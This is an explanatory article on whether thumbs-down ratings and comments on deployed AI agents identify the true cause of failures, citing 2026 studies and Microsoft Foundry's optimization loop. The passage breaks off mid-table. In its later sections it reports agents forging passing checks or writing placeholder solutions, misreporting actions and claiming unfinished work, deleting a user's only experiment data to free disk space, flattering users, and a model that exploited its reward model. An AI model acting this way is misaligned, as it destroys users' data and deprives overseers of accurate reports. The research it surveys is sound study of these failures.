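# Learning from Human Feedback on Deployed AI Agents: Do Ratings of Failures Identify What Went Wrong?

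## How deployed agents collect feedback and learn from it

An AI agent is a system that works on a task over many steps. It reasons about what to do, usually with a large language model, then calls software tools and acts on the results. Companies use agents to answer support requests, write code and analyze business data. People who use or supervise a deployed agent can report its mistakes, often by clicking a thumbs-down or leaving a short comment, and developers use those reports to change the agent. Whether the change helps depends a good deal on whether the reports lead developers to the cause of the failure, which may have occurred many steps before anyone noticed a problem.

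### Runs, steps and traces

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (papers often call it a trajectory or episode). It consists of steps, each of which is one message, decision or tool call. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in a step: the agent's internal reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and the observation it received. A trace is the stored record of a run's steps.

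Developers read traces much as programmers read the log of a crashed program, but mistakes are harder to find in a trace. A conventional program often throws an exception at the point of failure, while an agent can keep working long after it makes a mistake. Huo and colleagues describe a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Runs that resolve issues in software projects often exceed 40 steps, and the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

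How much a trace records also depends on its settings. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* (2026) describes a view that shows a run step by step, with model calls, messages, and the inputs and outputs of tools. But to protect privacy, Microsoft's documentation also recommends that teams stop recording message content in production unless they need it. With recording off, the trace lacks the prompts and responses, so reviewers can't use it to judge what the agent told a customer.

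### Who rates a run

The person who gives feedback, the rater, may be an end user, who asked the agent for something and sees what it delivers, or an operator, who supervises the agent for the organization that runs it. Organizations also ask experts to review selected runs afterwards, sometimes with the trace open. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building and running agents, gained a preview feature for this kind of expert annotation in November 2026 (Brady, 2026, *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*).

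Any of these people can give feedback as a binary verdict (thumbs-up or thumbs-down), a comment (a short free-text remark), or a correction, which states what the agent should have done. All three usually lack any reference to the agent's steps, so Huo and colleagues advise organizations to match each user's report with the trace and environment of the run before passing it to the people who debug the agent.

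### An invented example: the $240 refund

In this invented example, a support agent takes 12 steps to handle a refund on a $240 order. At step 3 it reads an outdated policy page that allows a 50% refund, but the current policy allows 80%. At step 7 it correctly computes 50% of $240 as $120. At step 9 a tool times out, and the agent retries successfully. At step 12 it tells the customer that the refund is $120, when the current policy allows $192. The operator clicks thumbs-down and writes "wrong amount, check your arithmetic".

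The operator is right about the amount but not the reason, though the guess is reasonable for someone looking at an order total and a refund that doesn't match it.

Failures with different causes can look very similar from the outside. Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning agent skills from production traces*, report what they call a real example from a retail support agent. A customer wanted to cancel a $33.00 order four hours after placing it. The agent said cancellation was free and promised a full refund, although the policy charges $5 after two hours, so only $28.00 was due. The system logged no error, and the response time was normal. The correct policy was in the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions that its developers write), but the agent failed to apply it, whereas the agent in the invented case applied the policy it found, which was out of date. Both customers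 were given a wrong dollar figure, but the two failures need different repairs.

### From the rating to a change

The feedback loop starts when the agent acts and the system stores a trace. A person then gives a verdict, a comment or a correction. Next, a developer or another model diagnoses a failed run by identifying the step, component or outside condition that caused the failure, which researchers call failure attribution. Finally, someone changes the system.

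Some methods use the diagnosis within the same task. Huo and colleagues describe one that restarts the agent from the faulty step with an explanation of the error. This may solve the current customer's problem, but it doesn't improve later runs. To improve those, developers have to change the model's weights, give the agent a stored lesson, or fix part of the system around the model.

Developers can use feedback to train the model further, which changes its weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training) and shifts its behavior in later runs, including in ways that nobody wrote down. Brady lists a Foundry service for this, Programmed Training, in which developers write the training loop and Microsoft supplies the processors. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports on another Microsoft method, Frontier Tuning, which adapts a model to a company's workflows by reinforcement learning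 (training by trial and reward). Microsoft argues that the most valuable data for it are the traces agents produce at work. The reward can come from a program instead of a human rating. When Microsoft staff trained gpt-oss-20b, a relatively cheap model, to extract structured data from documents such as invoices, a Python program compared each answer with the correct value of every field and set the reward. The model's score on 20 documents rose from 0.44 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness. An operator's click on a 12-step run is much less informative than that comparison, because the training procedure still has to divide the blame among the steps, a problem known as credit assignment.

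A stored lesson is a written rule drawn from past runs, which the system keeps outside the model and gives to the agent in later runs without changing the weights. Foundry's version is the "skill", which Komma and colleagues describe as a plain file of instructions that sits beside the system prompt. The agent sees a short description of the skill and loads the full text only when a task needs it. Developers can read a lesson, object to it and roll it back, which is an advantage over changing the weights, but they can also easily approve a bad one. For example, the operator's comment in the refund case could become the lesson "recheck the arithmetic before quoting a refund", and an agent that followed it would halve $240 again and still quote $120.

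Developers can also fix the parts around the model by rewriting a prompt, repairing a tool or replacing bad data. Gulf Air worked this way on two agents for analyzing its operations, which it put into service on November 9, 2026. According to Microsoft, the team generally ran difficult test questions in batches of 100, read the traces of the failures, and investigated whether each problem came from the instructions, a tool, the application's logic or the test itself. Colleagues who approached the agent differently found issues that the original tests had missed. This is a vendor's account of a customer, and the main result it reports is the team's confidence in its agents. It gives no figure for how often a diagnosis proved right, but its list of possible causes is still useful. In the refund case, the repair would probably be to take down the old policy page, which neither further training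 nor a better-worded prompt can do.

### Microsoft Foundry's loop in November 2026

Foundry offers all of these kinds of change and shows how far a large vendor has automated the path from a failure to a fix. In the loop Brady describes, developers first define the standard that the agent's answers should meet. They then look through production traces for a recurring failure, try a possible fix, and compare the changed agent with the version in service before starting again. As of November 2026, Insights, the tool that finds failures, is generally available, while the optimizer and the training options remain in preview, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

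Insights uses a GPT model of the developer's choice to make the first diagnosis. The model reads recent traces, groups recurring issues, and attaches to each one a severity, the supporting traces and a proposed next step. Microsoft says it automates this because there are too many conversations to read one by one and bad answers often leave no error in the logs. The process can therefore run without any thumbs-down ratings. People contribute their judgment through expert annotations, any feedback on runs that a team already collects, and the developer's review of what the model found.

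That review matters because Microsoft's *Turn Agent Insights into Improvements* (2026) calls an insight a finding to investigate and "not proof that its diagnosis is correct". Some findings point to an unavailable service, missing data or a broken tool, which rewording the agent's instructions cannot fix. Microsoft's separate guide to closed-loop evaluation (2026) tells developers to look for such causes before tuning anything. A rise in tool timeouts calls for infrastructure work, a surge of new kinds of request may call for new tools or policy rules, and a changed grading prompt can lower an agent's scores when its behavior has not changed.

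The feature that writes skills has its own safeguard against fabricated evidence. An analyst model drafts each lesson and must support it with quotations from the trace. The system drops any quotation it can't find in the trace, and any lesson left with no quotations. But an accurate quotation doesn't show that the quoted passage caused the failure. For example, an analyst model that attributed the failure to step 7 of the refund run could pass this check by quoting the calculation word for word.

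Next, a "reflector" model in the optimizer reads traces from evaluations, works out why the agent scored poorly and proposes changes, according to Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry*. Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026) says the optimizer can propose changes to instructions, skills, tools and model configurations. When it starts from an insight, however, the current preview can propose changes only to instructions and tool descriptions. It could propose an instruction for the refund agent to check the date of a policy page, but it could not update the page.

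To test a candidate, Foundry converts the recorded conversations into scenarios for a simulated user and has the agent respond afresh. It tests the unchanged agent first because, as Microsoft explains, an old failure may not recur, since model outputs vary and tools or data may have changed. Suppose someone replaces the policy page the day after the operator's complaint. The unchanged agent will now quote $192, and without that baseline, an instruction to recheck the arithmetic would appear to have fixed the error. Foundry avoids this mistake by measuring improvement only on failures that the unchanged agent reproduces. The agent calls its real tools during the test, so a refund agent could pay out money unless the team gives it an isolated copy of the payment system.

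Agent Optimizer never changes a production agent automatically; a developer decides whether to adopt a candidate. In the closed-loop guide, human reviewers also confirm the expected outcome of each sampled case. The candidate must then pass test cases held out from the optimizer, and it handles 5% and later 25% of new sessions before it takes over. These checks are sensible precautions against shipping a worse agent, but they are weaker tests of the original diagnosis, because a candidate can score better for reasons unrelated to the problem the model diagnosed.

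### Three questions behind one thumbs-down

The refund case raises three separate questions: whether the run failed, where it went wrong, and what change would prevent a repeat. Knowing whether the run failed does not answer the other two.

The run did fail. The customer heard $120 and was due $192, and the operator's verdict is accurate on any reading.

The error entered at step 3 and became visible at step 12. The comment instead points to the arithmetic at step 7, which was correct. Step 9 could also mislead a reader of the trace, because the agent retried a request there after a timeout. Microsoft lists unsafe retries after a timeout as a common failure of refund agents, since a repeated request can submit the same refund twice, but the retry in this run did no harm. If the agent had read the current policy at step 3 and otherwise continued in the same way, it would have quoted $192,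 which is roughly what makes step 3 the decisive error.

Finding step 3 does not settle what to change. If the agent could open both versions of the policy and picked the old one, a better search tool or an instruction to compare dates might help. If it could open only the old page, the agent made no avoidable mistake, and the person who maintains the policy pages has to act. The trace of a single run may not show which is true, since it records what the agent opened and not everything it could have opened. A repair can also work without any diagnosis. If the company's billing system already holds the correct refund, checking every quoted amount against it would have stopped the $120 at step 12, whether the error came from the policy page or the arithmetic.

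## What a thumbs-down or a short comment tells the system

The operator in the refund case would probably have clicked the same thumbs-down if the agent had read the current policy but multiplied incorrectly, or if it had looked up the wrong order. A rating like this does very little to help a developer find the error.

### How far a verdict narrows the search

Suppose a developer knows that exactly one of the 12 steps was at fault and, before reading any feedback, considers all of them equally likely. Each step then has a probability of 1/12. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that step k was at fault after a thumbs-down:

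P(k | thumbs-down) = P(thumbs-down | k) × P(k) ÷ Σ [P(thumbs-down | j) × P(j)]

The sum runs over all 12 steps j. If the operator is equally likely to click thumbs-down whichever step was at fault, P(thumbs-down | k) is the same for every step. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels and leaves P(k), which is still 1/12. The same cancellation happens when the starting probabilities are unequal, so a developer who already suspected step 3 would suspect it exactly as much after the click as before.

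The missing information can be measured in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying which of 12 equally likely steps went wrong takes log₂(12), or about 3.6 bits. For a 40-step coding run, it takes about 5.3 bits. A binary rating carries at most one bit on average, and here that information is only about whether the run failed.

Raters notice some errors more readily than others and miss some entirely, so the probabilities won't cancel perfectly. But the difference has to be large before it matters. If operators marked down 90% of the runs with an error in the final message and only 45% of the runs with an earlier error, a thumbs-down would raise the probability that the error was in step 12, the final message, from 8% to 15%. The uncertainty about which step contained the error would fall from 3.58 bits to 3.55.

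Verdicts become more useful when a team can compare many runs. If runs that opened the old policy page drew three times as many complaints as runs that opened the current one, a developer would have good reason to inspect the old page. The developer would identify the page from the traces, since the verdicts only sort runs into good and bad. The comparison can mislead, for example if the agent tends to open the old page in cases that are difficult for some other reason.

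### What comments and corrections add

The operator's comment, "wrong amount, check your arithmetic", combines an observation with a guess. The observation is true and useful, since it rules out complaints about the agent's tone or a refund that never arrived. If four of the 12 steps could have affected the amount, it supplies about 1.6 of the 3.6 bits needed to identify the faulty step. The guess appears to supply the other two by pointing to step 7, but the error was in step 3. A developer who believed the whole comment would be worse off than one who had only the thumbs-down, which doesn't rule out step 3.

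How much a developer should trust such a guess depends on how often raters guess correctly. If they name the right step half the time and otherwise pick one of the other 11 at random, each guess gives about 0.9 bits of information about which step failed. At 90% accuracy, it gives about 2.8 bits. Developers can't tell the accuracy from the wording, because an operator might write "check your arithmetic" after studying the trace or after only glancing at the order total. A team can estimate it only by checking a sample of comments against failures whose causes it has confirmed independently.

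A correction such as "the refund should be $192" doesn't name a step either, but it would have been more helpful in this case. The agent quoted exactly half of $240, so its multiplication was correct, and $192 is 80% of $240. Anyone who compared the two figures would ask where the agent got 50%, and they would find the policy page at step 3 of the trace. The operator is also more likely to be right about the correct refund, which company policy sets, than about what happened inside the run.

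### Repairing answers with three grades of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much different grades of feedback help a model repair a wrong answer. They took 500 difficult requests, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model that they assumed to be correct. Gemini 3 Flash then made four corrupted versions of each answer, 2,000 in total. One version swapped a cause with its effect, one deleted a crucial detail, one replaced a name or number, and one reversed a logical condition. In one example, a command to delete inactive users from a database became a command to delete every user. The researchers checked 64 of the corrupted answers by hand and found that 92.2% were clearly wrong.

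The model that planted each error also wrote three short replies in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the error ("You put < instead of >"), one said only what was wrong ("Check your if statement"), and one said only that the answer was wrong ("Nope"). A large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the corrupted answers, with and without feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision made the right fix.

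| Feedback the model received | Repaired by the large model | Repaired by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The figures above for the small model come from the paper's tables. The paper's text gives different ones, a rise from 42.7% with no feedback to 77.9% with a full fix. The gain is large in both sets of figures.

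A bare "wrong" produced about a third of the gain that the full fix produced, even though it gave no information about the error's location. A model revising a chat answer can search the whole answer for the error. Even without feedback, the large model found most of the planted errors because its prompt included an instruction to look for gaps and inaccuracies. The "wrong" verdict was further evidence that there was an error to find.

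A bare "wrong" didn't help with every kind of error. In an appendix's breakdown of the large model's results on the 400 answers used for the weaker grades, it lowered the repair rate for swapped causes and effects from 84.8% to 79.6%, but raised the rate on the other three kinds of error by about six points. The drop is about five answers in 100, so it may be chance. It may also be that a model that knows it made a mistake, but not where, sometimes changes a part that was correct.

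The experiment shows that true feedback helps, and that it helps more when it is more specific. It can't show what happens when feedback is mistaken, because the simulated user always knew which error the model had planted. The refund operator didn't know what had gone wrong. An agent run is also harder to repair than a chat answer, since the evidence may be dozens of steps back or outside the trace.

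Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested 1,000 cases of negative feedback from real conversations. The large model's revisions resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These numbers deserve less confidence than those for the planted errors, because human annotators who checked a sample agreed less with the judge. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 here and 0.81 for the planted errors. The judge also had no independent record of the correct answer and could assess only whether a revision did what the user asked. By that standard, a refund agent that carefully rechecked its multiplication and quoted $120 again might well count as having addressed the operator's comment.

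### The dispute over LLM judges

An earlier study of real conversations was much less encouraging. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In the later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, but praise was rare. Users mostly rephrased a request, pointed out an error with or without a correction, or asked for missing information. Feedback is also difficult to collect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

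Liu and colleagues then collected exchanges in which the user was dissatisfied and had a stronger model write two new answers to each request, one from the request alone and the other after reading the original answer and the user's complaint. A reward model, a model trained to score answers, compared the two. On the LMSYS data, it preferred the answer written with the feedback 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, and only 19% of the time when it couldn't. Using the content of the feedback in training improved a model's performance on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal to train on.

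Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring is largely at fault. They had an LLM judge (a language model that picks the better of two answers to a request) compare revisions made with and without feedback. For the large model, the judge preferred the revision made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest tied, even though those without feedback had repaired fewer of the planted errors. This result alone doesn't prove the judge wrong, because often both revisions had repaired the error, and the one made without feedback may have been better written.

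So they narrowed the comparison to cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. The judge should always prefer that revision. It did in 80.8% of 574 cases from the small model, but only 54.6% of 205 cases from the large one. On real conversations the figures were 54% and 34%.

The judge could recognize these errors when the answers differed in little else. It chose an original answer over its corrupted copy at least 96.6% of the time. Two revisions differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style. The judge also did worse on errors that a model had trouble finding. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could repair the error itself without feedback, and in 72.2% of those where it needed the feedback.

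This case against LLM judges is convincing where the errors were planted and the right answer was known. It is weaker for real conversations, where another model, whose agreement with human checks was low, decided which revisions had resolved the complaint. The 34% figure could reflect that model's mistakes as well as those of the judge that picked the better answer. The argument also doesn't fully explain the earlier results. When Liu and colleagues let their reward model see the complaint, the answers written with feedback lost most of their disadvantage but still didn't win. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models on feedback, and say only that they expect their findings to carry over to training. It is quite possible that a specific complaint helps repair the answer it refers to, while thousands of such complaints make poor training data.

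Agent developers can run into the same problem with judges. A judge that has not been given the current refund policy has no basis for preferring a quote of $192 to one of $120, and it may choose the $120 quote if that agent's message is friendlier. Giving the judge the operator's correction would be a simple precaution.

### Telling an agent only that something went wrong

An agent that inherits a failed run has to search a long history and may have to undo changes to files, orders or databases. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this situation for computer-use agents, which operate desktop applications with a mouse, a keyboard and sometimes typed commands. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents and, for each run, identified the earliest mistake that the agent never undid. They then restored the computer to its state at several points between 0 and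 25 steps after the mistake. At each point, an agent took over, with the earlier steps presented as its own history, and had up to 100 more steps to finish the task.

The benchmark has two versions of the prompt for the agent that takes over. One contains no warning, and the other contains a warning that the earlier steps include one or more serious errors that made the task fail, without giving their type or location. The second version is close to giving an agent a trace with a thumbs-down attached, so comparing the two would directly measure the effect of a bare verdict. But Hu and colleagues report results only for the version without the warning, so the size of that effect is unknown.

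Other results from Hu and colleagues suggest that it might be small. Agents that received no warning rarely recovered. At the most favorable takeover point, the best agent, GPT 5.5, completed 25.5% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. Averaged over the six agents, runs in which the agent remarked on a problem in the earlier work succeeded 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the other runs. When the takeover came five steps after the mistake, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a problem in 44% of its runs but completed none of those tasks. After further training on examples of successful recovery, a smaller model noticed 35.2% of the errors in its own failures, up from 19.9%, but completed only 1.9% of tasks, up from 0.2%.

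The difference between 15.6% and 12.2% is only a correlation, so a warning could have a larger or smaller effect. Errors that agents notice unaided may be easier to repair, in which case the difference overstates how much noticing helps. But agents that noticed nothing almost always carried on without revisiting the earlier work, and a warning would at least give them a reason to check it.

They would often have to look back a long way. In the failures that Hu and colleagues labeled, the median distance from the mistake to the first clear sign of it was 17 steps, and for 60% of the errors that became visible, the first sign came at the final step. In one run, an agent ordered nine trophies because it had miscounted the ten award categories in a document. A user who received them might write "one trophy short", which is true but directs attention to the order form instead of the document.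 The agent had already placed the order by then, so even a correct diagnosis couldn't have prevented it.

An operator's thumbs-down contains none of the details that Hu and colleagues gave a model when they needed successful recoveries to use as training examples. Even their least detailed hint identified the faulty step. If that failed, they added the observation that conflicted with the agent's assumption, and then the data that the error had affected.

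### What else a rating measures

A thumbs-down isn't conclusive evidence of failure either, because users also click it for reasons unrelated to the quality of the run. Suppose users mark down 60% of failed runs and 10% of successful ones. A thumbs-down then indicates a real failure 60% of the time if one run in five fails, but only 24% of the time if one in 20 fails.

Meta encountered several of these problems with the language models that play characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of these models. The team trained separate models to predict users' reactions to a message, including whether they would give it a thumbs-up, and considered using the predictions as a reward in reinforcement learning. It decided against this after finding four biases in the data.

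Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and reacted only later, when they got a concrete answer. A model trained on those reactions came to favor long answers over clarifying questions. The same could easily happen to a support agent that sensibly asks at step 2 which order the customer means but gets a thumbs-up only for its reply at step 12.

Thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of a conversation, when people say thanks and good night. The predictor therefore rewarded pleasantries and flattery, a problem OpenAI had already seen in ChatGPT. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. Finally, the predictions depended too much on the mood of earlier messages.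 A customer who is already angry about a late delivery may give a correct refund a poor rating.

The team's twelfth version, V12, had also gone badly. On conversations from users, the reward model scored V12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50% to 65% that was normal for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tried V12 on real users, the measure of how many people engaged with the characters rose by only 0.05%, and the measure of how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. V12 also used far more emojis.

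Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting: training had exploited quirks of the reward model instead of improving the conversations. They don't say that the reward came from users' thumbs, so V12 isn't a clean test of ratings as a training signal. They do cite the failure, along with the four biases, as a reason to use predicted reactions only to help choose among candidate answers for training. These were also social chats, judged by how much people used them, with no correct outcome to compare against. Support agents have an advantage, at least when the company can independently check the outcome, such as whether a refund was correct.

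Praise can also be unreliable because users sometimes give it for unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Some users praised a model for answering a request that it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, many of them were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. A system that reinforced whatever users liked would learn from those conversations too.

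A complaint can also be justified and still be a poor guide to how the agent should treat other people. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' paper, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The comment is a good reason to change that user's recipe, but not everyone else's. When the researchers used a model to sort the negative feedback from real conversations, it classified only 47.9% as applying to all users who might ask the same question. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%, so the exact share is uncertain. The researchers removed the rest of the feedback before running their tests on real conversations, and a company that adds users' comments directly to an agent's stored lessons would have to do the same.

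## What the rater can and cannot see

The operator in the refund case caught the error because they knew the current policy. The customer probably didn't know it, so a polite message offering $120 would look like a successful request and might well earn a thumbs-up.

Neither of them needed to open the trace to reach a verdict, and raters usually don't. They judge the result, often together with the agent's own summary of its work, so they rate a symptom, the point at which a failure becomes visible. Some failures are silent, meaning that the rater cannot see the error or harm in the result. Whether a failure is silent depends partly on who is looking. For example, the operator could see the problem with the $120 quote, but the customer could not.

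### What agents show their users

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agents, most of them computer-use agents. Some let the user click on a step to see the matching screenshot, and others showed the agent's activity in a recording with a progress bar. Some offered only a playback of screenshots, with no log of the agent's actions. Most ran the whole task without asking the user to confirm anything.

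Even when a log exists, it may be wrong. When eight people tried three of these agents, the most common error was that the agent listed one action and took another. In a travel task, the agent listed "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed July 9 selected. In a grocery task, the agent's final summary included items that weren't in the cart. A user who relied on the agent's account would have approved both.

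Public records of agent failures contain many errors that people discovered late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded 695 incidents from two public databases. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. In one case, a coding agent reversed the logic of an access check, so it admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went out with the flaw. These counts can't show how common unnoticed failures are, because an incident enters a public database only after somebody notices it.

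### Errors and damage in successful runs

Estimating what a verdict on the result leaves out requires reading the traces of successful runs too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* for 2,518 runs on three sets of test tasks: repairing software, working in a computer terminal, and analyzing biological data. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into 78 types. The tasks came with automatic checks of the final result, which stand in here for a rater who sees only that result.

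By their counts, 343 runs solved the task despite a mistake, about 30% of all successful runs. In software repair, the share was 44%. Because the agent had recovered, a user would have no reason to complain. A thumbs-up would apply to the whole run, including the mistake, even though the same mistake could make the next run fail.

Serious damage was much rarer. Two language models audited the runs for unsafe actions and found an irreversible, destructive action in 3 to 14 of the successful runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%), depending on which auditor is used. In one example, an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, so a user who had asked only for the build might be pleased until they looked for the experiment. Test environments usually contain little that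 anyone would miss, so these percentages are a poor guide to what happens on a company's live systems.

Across successful and failed runs, the main auditing model flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of them overwritten files, deleted data or destroyed databases. It classified none of them as necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent had acknowledged no risk. The annotators had labeled 54% of these steps as correct, which suggests that showing raters the trace may not solve the problem. They were looking for mistakes that led the task astray, and an agent can delete someone's files and still finish the task.

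Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success. Some wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended, scientific tasks where no automatic check could expose them. The paper gives no count of these runs, so we can't tell how often a "successful" result was fabricated.

An agent's own report is unlikely to reveal what the rater cannot see. In 38.5% of runs, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged its first mistake. When it did, the reason was usually an error message from the environment. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its own first mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery and self-detection results directional because they rest on smaller samples.

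In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the annotators had labeled the last step as correct, and the paper calls these failures silent. A rater who opens the trace at the end, a natural place to start, will usually find nothing wrong there. A user may still notice such a failure at once, for example when the repaired software crashes.

### Finding the first error

Reading further back brings a different difficulty, because one error tends to produce others. In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. For errors of reasoning and planning, the figures were 35% and 46%. A rater who scrolls through the trace and stops at an obviously failed command will therefore often have found a consequence of the original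 error. (Language models did this sorting, and two of them agreed only moderately well, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Zhou and colleagues watched people attempt this search. Their eight participants each gave agents five tasks, including booking travel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, and playing the cooking game Overcooked. For four of the five tasks, participants checked only the final result. If it looked wrong, they typically reviewed the listed actions and screenshots in order from the beginning.

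Participants missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. Two were hotel bookings where what counted as an error was debatable, since an agent might pick a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. In the other three, all games of Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong and searched the history for the cause, but didn't find the first error. The agent had kept acting after its mistake, so they expected it to correct itself later and passed over the step containing the error. Each participant did the Overcooked task once, so three of eight missed the error. Eight attempts are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but these misses are direct evidence that a person can notice a bad result, look for the cause, and not find it.

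A larger experiment by the same team had 48 participants supervise simulated agents through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a planted error, and participants could click on any step and mark it as the first wrong one. In some trials they checked the work only at the end, while in others the system also stopped at intermediate points it chose to minimize the expected time. The extra stops cut the average trial from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them. One participant complained that with a single check at the end, "I don't know which step to check." The stops saved about 29% of the time when the error came early but made the task slightly slower when it came late.

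The researchers planted the errors, so they could have measured how often participants marked the right step, but they report times and preferences instead. Even a high score would have been hard to apply to deployed agents, because these runs were short and participants had good reason to expect an error.

Studies of debugging tools come closer to measuring diagnosis, but their participants are specialists. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes an experiment in which 12 participants, half computer science students and half PhD candidates, looked for known bugs in the programs that run agents. In one task, they had 12 minutes to work out why an agent couldn't build and test a Google software library. A bug prevented the agent from connecting to the container where the software was supposed to run. This task does have a right answer, but searching an agent's program for a bug is rather different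 from explaining a bad refund.

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers edit an agent's earlier messages. Six participants, most of whom had built agents before, used it to list the errors in two failed runs. They then spent 30 minutes with the tool trying to debug a single failed run, which is much more effort than users put into a thumbs-down.

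*DiLLS* (2026), a study of another tool for multi-agent systems, gives one reason researchers don't always grade such diagnoses. It argues that diagnosis depends so much on a person's experience, opinions and skills that it is hard to supply a correct answer to compare against. Participants had to point to evidence for each failure and propose a remedy, but the study didn't apply the remedies to see whether they worked. Practitioners have the same trouble. One of the 12 people interviewed for *XAgen* (2025) described three agents working in a loop and asked how to divide credit for the task among them. Another sometimes waited ten minutes to check a fix.

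None of these studies measures how accurately ordinary users or operators name the cause of an agent's failure, so they give developers no figure for deciding how much to trust a comment such as "check your arithmetic".

### What users notice and report

More is known about which failures people complain about. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They left out cases where the agent lacked the ability to do the job. They found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories.

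The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the total, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents that ignored an instruction accounted for 13.0%, and agents that strayed from the agreed or expected course for 11.5%. Another 10.3% of the reports were about agents that claimed to have done something they hadn't. One user learned only later that an agent had skipped one of the 15 files it was supposed to update. The researchers acknowledge that Reddit posts are a skewed sample, because people post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them, and these communities are full of programmers.

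The team then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, first asking them to recall a failure without prompting. Only 36 described a specific one, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When participants read short scenarios instead, every category had happened to at least one of them. Excessive flattery had happened to 13 of the 16 people shown that scenario, yet no one had mentioned it unprompted. A company that asks its operators once a month what has been going wrong should expect similar gaps in their answers.

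Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Bypassing a security control ranked near the top for seriousness. The categories they considered more serious were generally the ones they expected to be harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 (−1 would be a perfectly reversed order). If this result holds, it suggests that complaints overrepresent minor failures.

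But the noticeability ratings are participants' opinions, and nobody tested whether they would have missed these failures. People who had experienced a failure also tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so part of the correlation may reflect which categories were unfamiliar. Only 1 of 14 participants had known an agent to expose private information, and a survey of users can't show whether such failures are rare or users never find out about them.

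Developers can often learn little from what users do after a failure. One participant found that an agent had changed too much, discarded all its work and redid the fix by hand, then rated the failure as only "slightly serious". In two of Zhou and colleagues' trials, people found errors in a spreadsheet and corrected the file themselves without telling the agent. Of the longer-term measures that participants described in Mittal and colleagues' study, the most common was changing the agent's instructions, at 36%. For misreported work, participants tended to favor checking the output by hand. A user can check output without a theory of what went wrong, but usually needs one to write a new instruction, and will write the wrong instruction if they have misread the cause.

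### Which failures reach the developer

To see how much this selection can matter, suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 100 fail. Raters can see 60 of the failures, and the other 40 are silent. They give a thumbs-down to 20% of the visible failures. They also give a thumbs-down to 1% of all other runs, for reasons unrelated to whether the run failed, such as a slow reply.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Expected thumbs-down |
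|---|---|---|
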